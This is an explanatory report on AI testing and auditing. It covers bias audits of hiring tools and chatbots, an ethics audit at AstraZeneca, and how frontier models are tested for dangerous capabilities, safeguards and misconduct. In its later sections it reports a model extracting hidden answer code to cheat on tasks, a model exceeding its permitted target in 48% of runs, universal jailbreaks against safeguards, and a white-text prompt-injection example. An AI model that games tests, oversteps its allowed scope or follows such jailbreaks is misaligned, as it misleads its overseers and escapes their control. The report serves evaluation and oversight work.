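# Do testing and auditing make AI safer? Methods, expert opinion and evidence

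## What are AI testing and auditing, and what would count as success?

AI testing and auditing are ways of checking how an AI system behaves and how the organisation behind it manages the risks. Testers run the system and score what it does. Auditors compare the system, or the company that built it, with a set of criteria and report a judgement. Such checks are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety, and many people want them for AI. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 proposed measures against AI risks from 13 prominent frameworks and sorts them into 23 subcategories. Testing and auditing is the largest, with 127 measures from 12 of the 13 frameworks. That count shows how popular the idea is, but Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether any of the measures work.

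Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications, and an employer with 5,000 applicants interviews the 200 who score highest. The software may mark down people over fifty, or people with gaps in their work history, without anyone having intended it. Applicants see only a rejection, so someone has to check the software to find out. Specialists use several overlapping terms for the ways of checking.

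An evaluation, or test, runs an AI system on chosen inputs and scores what it does. A tester could feed the hiring tool a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in date of birth and compare the scores the tool gives them. The result means little until someone has decided what the test is for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends starting from the decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a system. The evaluator then works out how harm could occur and which abilities the system would need to cause it, and finally sets the level at which such an ability counts as dangerous.

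Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. To test software that scores applications, a red-teamer might hide an instruction to award full marks in white text. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights non-profit in Washington, points out that the term covers two jobs. Looking for unforeseen harms calls for a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while checking whether a particular safeguard works may call for specialists and a fixed protocol.

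An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement. An auditor might run the same date-of-birth test on the hiring tool, but would also need a standard for how large a gap is too large and a report that others can use to hold the vendor to account. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) includes accountability in its definition of an audit and leaves out academic studies that measure bias without naming a target or aiming for any consequence.

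Certification adds a formal statement, from a recognised body, that a product or organisation meets a set of requirements. A buyer can then rely on the certificate without reading the evidence. The European Union's AI Act has a near relative, the conformity assessment. In certain cases this falls to a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?*

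An impact assessment, usually done before launch, identifies how a system could harm the people it affects. For the hiring tool, it might identify a risk that recruiters will stop reading applications themselves once they have scores to rely on, which tests of the software alone would not reveal.

### What the examiner looks at

In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how the provider develops its software and controls quality. A technology-oriented audit of the hiring tool would compare scores across groups of applicants. A process-oriented audit of its vendor would examine who checked the training data, whether anyone has to test a new version before release, and where complaints go.

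There is a case for auditing both a vendor's procedures and the tool itself, because a vendor with exemplary procedures can still ship a biased tool, and a tool that scores people fairly may stop doing so after an update. Process audits can also trace a fault to its source, such as training data with few older applicants. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, should examine the company as a whole. One of their reasons is that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

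How widely to search is a separate choice. Bogen arranges assessments on a scale of scope, from open exploration to a single measurement.

| Scope | What the assessor does | With the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Searches broadly for harms, including ones on no existing list | Let applicants, recruiters and disability groups try the tool and record whatever goes wrong |
| Structured | Works through a set list of harms | Go through discrimination, privacy, accessibility and security in turn |
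| Focused | Studies one harm in depth, with several methods | Study age bias through the scores, the training data and the recruiters' habits |
| Specific | Checks one metric or requirement | Compare the selection rates of two groups |

Regulators can attach consequences to a single metric, and buyers can use it to compare vendors. New York City's law on hiring tools uses a metric called the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), a talk on the same framework, Bogen called the law's approach excellent for comparing results across organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. Exploratory work could find those, but it is expensive to do well and gives a company that assesses itself plenty of room to avoid awkward subjects. Bogen recommends doing both and using the exploratory work to find questions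 for the narrower tests.

### Who does the examining

Most assessment begins inside the company that builds the system. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some leading models before release. Non-profits such as METR also evaluate frontier models. Accounting and consulting firms such as Deloitte and Accenture sell AI audits, as do small specialist companies and some law firms. Academics and journalists often investigate without asking the company's permission.

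These people come from different professions and mean different things by "audit". Modern financial auditing goes back to a British act of 1844, which required company directors to give investors audited accounts. The accounting scholar Michael Power later described auditing as a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Social scientists use "audit study" for a field experiment that often sets out to expose an injustice. In the best-known case, which Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. An "audit" of an AI hiring tool may therefore mean either an accountant's assurance to the vendor's customers or a researcher's attempt to expose the tool's faults.

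Bogen's second dimension, independence, helps to distinguish such cases. A developer's team reviewing its own product is at the low end. Internal audit departments and outsiders under contract are in the middle. People with no tie to the company, who sometimes work without its knowledge, are at the high end. An assessor's position depends on how much control the company has over which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public. Third parties, who belong to neither the developer nor the customer, can therefore differ in independence. METR has evaluated models in partnership with their developers, and it warned in 2024 that nobody should mistake that work for meaningful oversight.

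Two audits of hiring tools show how much audits in the middle of the range can vary. HireVue, which sold software for assessing video interviews, hired the audit firm ORCAA. HireVue made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report, and the report did not disclose how much the company had influenced its wording. Its competitor pymetrics had its tool audited by academic researchers, who published their contract, audit protocol and budget. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings, and the company paid the researchers' university through a research grant before they delivered results. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

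More independent assessors usually have less access. An employee can examine the training data, question the engineers and test a version that is months from release, but may need permission to share the findings, and outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable report. A journalist can publish anything but normally sees only the public product, after launch, when harm may already have begun. Most outside assessors of AI can only send a system inputs and read its outputs, according to Brundage and colleagues. This can miss serious problems, because a system may pass statistical tests for bias while relying on stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal. Legal power can give independent reviewers more access. The US Justice Department's settlement with Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements required the company to give an outside reviewer specified information and let a court resolve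 disputes.

### From a test to less harm

Bogen sorts the aims of AI testing and auditing into informing, evaluating, communicating and changing behaviour, and observes that nearly all of them assume someone will reduce the risks the assessor finds. For an audit to reduce harm to older applicants, the auditor must get access to the system, detect the problem and report it. Someone must then fix the problem, and the fix must make the harms fewer or milder. If any of these five steps fails, the audit won't help those applicants, and each step needs its own evidence.

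Access means that the assessor can examine the version and settings employers use. A record of what the assessor saw, including the version number, is enough to check whether the assessor had this access.

Detection is harder to establish. The detection rate is the share of systems with a given problem that a test flags. Researchers can't calculate it from audits of ordinary products, because nobody knows how many faulty products passed. They need systems whose faults they already know, for instance because they planted them.

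An adverse finding, one that reports a possible hazard, must then reach someone with the power to act on it. An investigator could check this by comparing what the auditors found with what the vendor's managers, its customers or a regulator received. Companies that test themselves can choose methods likely to make the product look good, or report good results and omit bad ones. If the assessor decides before testing what result would count as a problem, that result is harder to explain away later.

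Remediation is a change that corrects the problem. A vendor's announcement is weak evidence of remediation. A repeat test of the changed tool is stronger evidence, preferably with new test cases, because the vendor may have tuned the software to the old ones. Companies' record of fixing problems is mixed. Bogen cites research that found companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations, while Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in models and that the developers addressed them before release.

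Even a successful repair may not make hiring fairer. Recruiters may have ignored the score all along, or the employer may switch to another biased product. Evidence of an improvement has to show who got interviews and jobs before and after the repair, and how many older people lost a fair chance.

A hypothetical example shows how much the possible measures of success can differ. Suppose 100 hiring tools share the same age bias. Auditors get adequate access to 80 of them and detect the bias in 56. The finding reaches someone who can act on it in 50 cases, 25 vendors change their tools, and 20 of those changes help older applicants. Counting audits gives 80 and counting problems found gives 56, but both figures would be the same if every vendor ignored the findings.

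A count of problems is also ambiguous because it rises when products get worse or when auditors get better at their work, and falls when vendors fix problems before an audit or when auditors stop looking hard.

Audits can also increase harm. If a superficial audit persuades more employers to buy a biased hiring tool, the tool harms more applicants. Critics call this audit washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of New York's hiring-tool audits, which discuss how an audit might comply with the law but still be an incomplete check for bias.

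Comparing similar systems with and without audits over time would measure how audits affect harm. The systems need to be similar because companies that volunteer for audits may be more careful, and their products would then have done less harm anyway. Assigning audits at random addresses this problem if there are enough systems. Following both groups over time separates the effect of the audit from industry-wide changes, such as better software. The comparison also has to include whatever replaces a tool that its vendor withdraws. If employers go back to human screening, the résumé experiment suggests that discrimination may well continue.

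Most writing on AI audits offers weaker evidence. Birhane and colleagues gathered documented consequences of audits from many fields, deliberately counting many kinds of impact, from fines to media coverage. Their cases show that real change can follow an audit, but without a comparison group, it's unclear how much of that change would have happened anyway.

Audits may also deter, meaning that the prospect of an audit changes conduct before anyone has found anything. This possible benefit skips most of the chain. A vendor who expects an age-bias test next year may run one this year and quietly fix the tool, so the auditor finds nothing to report. Brundage and colleagues write that anticipating independent review may encourage developers to invest in safeguards earlier, but they do not measure this effect.

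The strength of the effect should depend on the chance of an audit, the chance that it detects the fault, and the cost to the company if it does. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, a detection rate of one half and a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of leaving a fault alone is $50,000, so a company that considered only money would not spend $200,000 to repair it.

Deterrence also complicates the comparison. If every vendor knows it might be audited, those that aren't may have improved too, and comparing them with the audited ones will make audits look less useful than they are. A fair comparison needs some companies that have no prospect of being audited. But the prospect of an audit can also have the opposite effect. Bogen notes that company lawyers may resist writing down the results of internal tests, for fear that investigators will later demand to see them.

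## How is an AI system audited for bias and other ethical problems?

An ethics audit compares an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with principles such as fairness and privacy. It consists largely of writing things down, because the auditors need a record of what the developers intended, built and found, though company lawyers may dislike having test results in writing. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a model that later writers still use. Most of the team worked at Google, and they designed the audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch, when the company can still change or drop the product.

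### From scoping to follow-up

Raji and colleagues illustrate their five stages with two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other is a tool that helps child-protection staff screen reports of abuse.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for, which principles it should meet, whom it could affect and how severe the harms might be. An error by the photo booth annoys or excludes a customer, whereas an error by the screening tool could split up a family or leave a child in danger. Affected people should have a say at this stage. Raji and colleagues want outside experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

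The next stage, mapping, mostly concerns people inside the company. The auditors find out who built each part and interview them, since decisions that make sense to individual teams can cause problems in combination. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For the photo booth, the list would include failures affecting autistic customers and people from cultures where a straight face is expected in formal photographs.

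The auditors then collect documents. A datasheet describes where the training data came from and which people it covers, and a model card describes the model's purpose and how well it works for different groups. About 78% of the people in the photo booth's training pictures are 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test the booth on older faces. If documents are missing, the auditors may have the product team write them.

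Auditors first test for the failures ranked highest in the analysis. They rate each risk by likelihood and severity, and update the ratings as results come in.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage, write a report and agree a repair plan with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training pictures and a screen that asks customers before switching on the automatic shutter. The company might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool. Raji and colleagues have no answer to how similar the results for two groups have to be. Safety engineers usually work to an agreed level of tolerable risk, but ethics auditors have no equivalent. The plan also depends on the goodwill of the auditors' employer, whose interests they share.

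Later work added steps to the start and end of the process. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, summarises a 2024 study by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts and reviewed 435 audit tools. Their version starts with finding out that an organisation uses an AI system, which an employee would know but a rejected applicant might not. It ends with explaining the results widely and pressing for change. Auditors have also had to adapt to products built on another company's language model. One scheme has separate audits for the model's developer, the model itself and the application that people use.

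In practice, AI auditing is not very standardized. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Just 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. More than three quarters used data to check accuracy or fairness, but only about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Although 41% considered it critical to involve the people most at risk, only two auditors supplied documents showing they had done so. Client confidentiality may partly explain why so few supplied them.

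Follow-up was also weak. In the same survey, 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that nobody made. An auditor who had only ever had one recommendation ignored would count towards the second figure, so it does not show how often organisations ignore recommendations. Some auditors use the prospect of publication to give the company a deadline. The academics who audited pymetrics's hiring tool agreed to give the company 30 days to deal with any negative finding before they published.

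### Ways of testing for bias

Many auditors compare how often a system makes mistakes about different groups. The news organisation ProPublica did this with a score that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Gender Shades, an audit of facial-analysis software, also compared error rates.

An audit's result depends on which errors the auditor counts. Suppose a score predicts reoffending for two groups of 200 people, and half of each group go on to reoffend. In group A, it wrongly flags 20 people who don't reoffend and misses 40 who do. In group B, it wrongly flags 40 and misses 20. The score is correct for 70% of each group, so an auditor who compares only overall accuracy would find no difference. But people in group B who don't reoffend are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group A. Reid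 Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system can't be fair by every measure at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice between measures.

Comparing error rates also requires knowing the right answers. An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

Auditors can test a system for bias by sending it matched inputs, which differ in one attribute and should therefore get the same treatment. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, used this method to test Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. They took example questions published by Amazon and rewrote them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, using software based on linguists' records. They also made versions without punctuation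 and with typing errors. This gave them 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's app.

Rufus gave more wrong answers in several of the dialects, and one feature of grammar accounted for a large share of them. When a question about a product contained the word "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong. When the same kind of question left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, it got 25 of 36 wrong and searched for other products instead of answering. Because the finding is so specific, engineers can train the chatbot on such questions and run the test again.

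Changing only one attribute of a text is harder than it sounds. Harvey and colleagues examined paired tweets from earlier research, in which online workers had rewritten African American English in standard English. The workers had often softened the tone too, and in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing. A model that reacts badly to swearing would then look biased against the dialect. Software also made mistakes when rewriting text. It left some of the Chicano English questions identical to the originals, and changed some Appalachian ones so much that the researchers had to discard and redo them. They also caution that their results show worse service for text in a dialect, and that people who speak the dialect may write differently.

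Single questions are not enough to audit a system that adapts to each user, such as a site that chooses which job advertisements to show. An auditor can recruit real users, or create accounts for invented users who differ from each other in only one respect, then record what the site shows each of them. Scraping, in which a program collects pages in bulk, allows larger samples without the company's help, but it often breaks a website's terms of service. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law was the biggest barrier, because a US computer-crime statute might apply. One federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the statute, but courts were divided.

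Some auditors build a copy of the system and test that. Harvey and colleagues imitated Amazon's chatbot Rufus using a different language model and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy's responses matched Rufus's more than 90% of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure how often Rufus gave wrong answers.

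With enough access, an auditor can read the data and code directly. At pymetrics, the academics checked whether the company had correctly programmed its own fairness test and whether its models used demographic data as an input. They also looked for ways that an attacker, a careless employee or a mistaken assumption about the data could let an unfair model through. According to Kun, pymetrics passed every check. The audit established that the company properly applied its chosen definition of fairness, a minimum impact ratio.

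### The impact ratio, worked through

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a hiring tool advances 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women to an interview.

- Men's selection rate: 200 ÷ 500 = 40%
- Women's selection rate: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
- Impact ratio for women: 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The tool would have reached 0.8 by advancing 128 women, eight more than it did. At the men's rate it would have advanced 160, so it could have satisfied the rule and still advanced 32 fewer women than equal treatment would have.

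The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job discrimination law, now plans to rescind. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency projected a final decision in November and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree notes that the agency's published plans do not themselves change the law.

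Whatever happens to the rule, the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the commission, treats this as the central question about any screening device under civil rights law. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large pool but would be useless to the employer. An employer may be able to defend a tool with a low ratio by showing that it measures something the job requires. To judge either case, an auditor needs evidence about how people perform once hired.

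Small groups cause a different problem because a single decision can change the result. In the example above, if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap of ten percentage points or more would arise by chance in only about one in 500 such pools. If only ten women had applied, advancing four of them would give a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates, but advancing three would give 0.75, which fails the test. The chief scientist of pymetrics told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that sample size was a real obstacle for groups such as transgender and intersex people, and that the law did not require clients to assess very small groups.

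Calculating a separate ratio for each characteristic can also hide what happens to people who have two of those characteristics. Suppose 400 people apply and the tool advances the following numbers.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| 40 and over | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| All | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The ratio is 1 by both sex and age. But older women advance at 30% and younger women at 50%, a ratio of 0.6, and younger men also advance at only 30%. Auditors can calculate ratios for every combination, but each extra characteristic makes the groups smaller, so chance can again distort the results.

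The calculation leaves out people who never apply. If 100 of the 400 women in the first example, all of whom the tool would have rejected, hear about its reputation and don't apply, the tool advances 120 of 300, or 40%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 1, although no more women get interviews. An employer that advertises only where young men will see it could get an excellent ratio in the same way.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

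Before running any of these tests, someone has to decide which systems to examine and against what standard, which can be the harder part in a large company. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, which had more than 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit in late 2021. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate at the time, which is a reason to treat the favourable parts of the account with some caution.

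An outside professional services firm audited AstraZeneca against the ethical principles the company had published a year earlier. The firm reviewed the company's procedures and looked closely at selected projects, but it did not test any models. This surprised some staff, one of whom said of the questions about paperwork, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Outsiders who hear that a company has had an AI audit could easily be confused too. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the case study, warns that claims of having been audited can create a false sense of security when people don't share an understanding of what the audit involved.

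AstraZeneca struggled to decide what the audit should cover. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians objected to new rules for methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples instead of a definition. The list excluded a routine statistical test but included an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial. This approach was practical, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore had to rely on the business to pick projects for close review, and a department could, in principle, have withheld its worst project.

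Common standards were difficult too, because AstraZeneca's divisions operated independently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of contracts and money. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same compliance checks everywhere and letting each division adapt the more open-ended search for risks. Systems bought from suppliers were another problem. The principles called for inclusive training data, but when the auditors asked about the data behind one purchased system, an employee admitted to having tried and failed to get access to it. A company that audits only the systems it builds also has an incentive to buy the risky ones instead.

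The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, yet it was unclear how to measure its success. The auditors asked developers open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists, which can turn into box-ticking. These questions led to some of the most productive discussions, but the answers don't give the company a score to compare from year to year.

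Mökander and Floridi saw AstraZeneca change before the auditors arrived. Because an audit was coming, managers discussed the principles with their teams, and divisions set up procedures they could show the auditors. This is some evidence that an approaching audit can change a company's procedures, as advocates of auditing hope, but the researchers did not measure whether any of AstraZeneca's AI systems behaved differently as a result.

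## How are frontier models tested for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour?

AstraZeneca's auditors didn't need to test a model, but frontier models need a lot of testing because they have so many uses that even their developers must experiment to find out what a new one can do. Capability tests check whether a model could help with a biological or cyber attack, or do dangerous work by itself. Human uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get the model to give help it should refuse, and behaviour tests look for deception and other misconduct that nobody asked for.

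Developers use the results to apply their safety frameworks, their published rules on which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes between models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons and models that could help make new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model in the first category but not the second, partly because it shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model out of the second category. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for another model, Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than before.

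### Testing what a model can do

A capability test starts from a threat model, which sets out a possible path to harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main formats. Question sets are the cheapest. A second model grades the answers using a marking guide written by experts in the field, and AISI checks those grades against human ones. In agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps. In a hacking task, for example, the model might have to find a piece of text, called a flag, hidden in a target computer system, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Expert red-teamers can follow up anything that looks odd, but they cover fewer scenarios and usually try each one only once. AISI planned to start with automated tests that take a few days, and to add manual work lasting up to several weeks if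 the first results were worrying.

Testers can't have someone build a weapon to see whether a model would help, so they use safer substitutes, such as questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure. They then need evidence that performance on the substitute reflects the dangerous ability. They also need to test every step on the path to harm. AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was only weak evidence of low ability in the others.

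A high score shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, provided it didn't cheat. A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Trying to do so is called elicitation. Testers can reword the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, get round its safeguards or give it better tools. They should do this on different tasks from the ones they score, or they may tune the model to the test and overestimate its ability.

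Test results can depend heavily on the software around the model, called the harness, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for what happens after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains why the harness matters more now that models work through long tasks instead of answering single questions. During a long task, a model can lose track of what it has already found. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises with a harness that preserved the relevant information as the work got longer. A harness that retries failed actions may also let a model finish a task that it would never complete with a simpler harness.

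A model's score also depends on its budget for the test. When AISI raised the limit in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the highest limit, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. A model that succeeds in only 2% of attempts can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average.

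OpenAI says the choice of harness should depend on the claim being tested. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best setup a capable user could put together. To compare two models, they should use the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness or set of harnesses, even though each model might do better with its own harness. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it asks them to include its own harness, Codex, when they test its models. But much of this advice would make its models look more dangerous, which is a reason to take it seriously.

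### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, shows how these choices fit together and how much can depend on one of them (METR, 2026).

METR was concerned with loss of control. In a report on an earlier OpenAI model, METR had said this could happen if a model automated AI research or replicated itself without permission. The conclusions about Sol concern the automation of AI research. If AI did all the research, AI development could become too fast for people to oversee.

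OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex and answered a questionnaire about its safety claims.

**Tasks and human baseline.** METR used its standard set of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and measures each one's difficulty by the average time of those who succeed. The professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. They are new to each task, so they probably take longer than an expert who already knew the project.

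**Tools and elicitation.** METR usually tries a model on a small set of practice tasks first, chooses a harness and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each scored task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, with a limit on tokens and time. For Sol, METR reports results from a simple general-purpose harness called ReAct.

**Scoring.** A program scores each run. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person would need:

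chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the time the model takes, since models usually finish much faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, an earlier model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

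Before accepting the scores, METR's reviewers look for cheating, which means exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. They detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model they had tested with ReAct. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs.

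| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A model's measured success rate depends on how cheating is scored. If a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

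METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the top threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, so the most elaborate measurement in the evaluation contributed little to its main conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) then rated Sol below "High", a lower threshold, for self-improvement. METR's published conclusion does not confirm this rating, because a model below Critical can still reach High. OpenAI treated Sol as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and released it with safeguards for both.

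METR's tasks had also fallen short earlier in June, when METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, for Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. In November, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Questionnaires and interviews can cover things that no set of tasks does, such as how much a model speeds up the company's own research, but they make the result depend more on whether the company's answers are accurate and complete. METR's November review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,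 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Human uplift trials

A model that does very well in capability tests may still add little to the danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Researchers test this with human uplift trials, which compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools, such as internet search. Ideally, the researchers assign people to the two groups at random.

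Suppose 80 people without training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Of the 40 with only internet access, 12 (30%) succeed, compared with 18 (45%) of the 40 who also have the model. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance in about one trial in five. Researchers running a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that mattered or report one that didn't exist.

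The result also depends on who takes part. A model may help beginners follow a standard procedure but not help specialists solve a new problem, or the reverse. AISI therefore advises matching the participants to the attacker in the threat model. Researchers also have to decide how long participants get and how to make sure they try hard, because someone who gives up after an hour poorly represents an attacker determined to cause harm.

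Such trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model and every risk, so AISI uses them to interpret cheaper tests. If a trial shows that a model gives people a worrying amount of help, testers can note how that model scored on automated questions and look more closely at any later model that scores at least as well. This works only if scores on the questions continue to track what people can do with a model's help.

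### Testing safeguards

Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The safety of releasing such a model therefore depends largely on its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse and adding separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Red-teamers test these safeguards by trying to get the forbidden help. They record whether they succeed, how much effort it takes, how useful the answers are and whether they have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many requests.

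Testers have to use attacks as strong as the ones the safeguards are supposed to stop. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them, including in longer, multi-step tasks. They built their own harness to apply it automatically. Testers who had tried only simple prompts could have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger than they were. But OpenAI points out that testers with far more time and money than any likely attacker will make the risk look worse than it is.

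A system that refused everything would pass any safeguard test, so testers also need to count how many legitimate requests a system blocks. Anthropic temporarily made the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 more cautious than usual while it worked on reducing false alarms. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though how much that shows depends on how hard people had looked.

Results also depend on whether testers examine the model alone or the product that customers use. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with security work that was legitimate or could be used for good or harm. This helps show how much the other safeguards need to block, but not how often a malicious customer would succeed.

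### Testing how a model behaves

Behaviour tests check what a model does when it has the chance to misbehave. For example, a tester might give it a task it can't complete without breaking the rules, and see whether it breaks them or admits failure. OpenAI built such a test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence of improvement on one known problem, but a test modelled on a past incident may not reveal new kinds of misconduct.

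Developers use automated auditors to search more widely. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as "the model is managing a company's accounts and finds that its manager has hidden a loss". One model, the auditor, turns this into a conversation with the model under test. It plays the manager and the other people involved, makes up emails and files, and adapts to what the other model does. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sabotage and other misconduct. Researchers can read the transcripts with the worst scores themselves.

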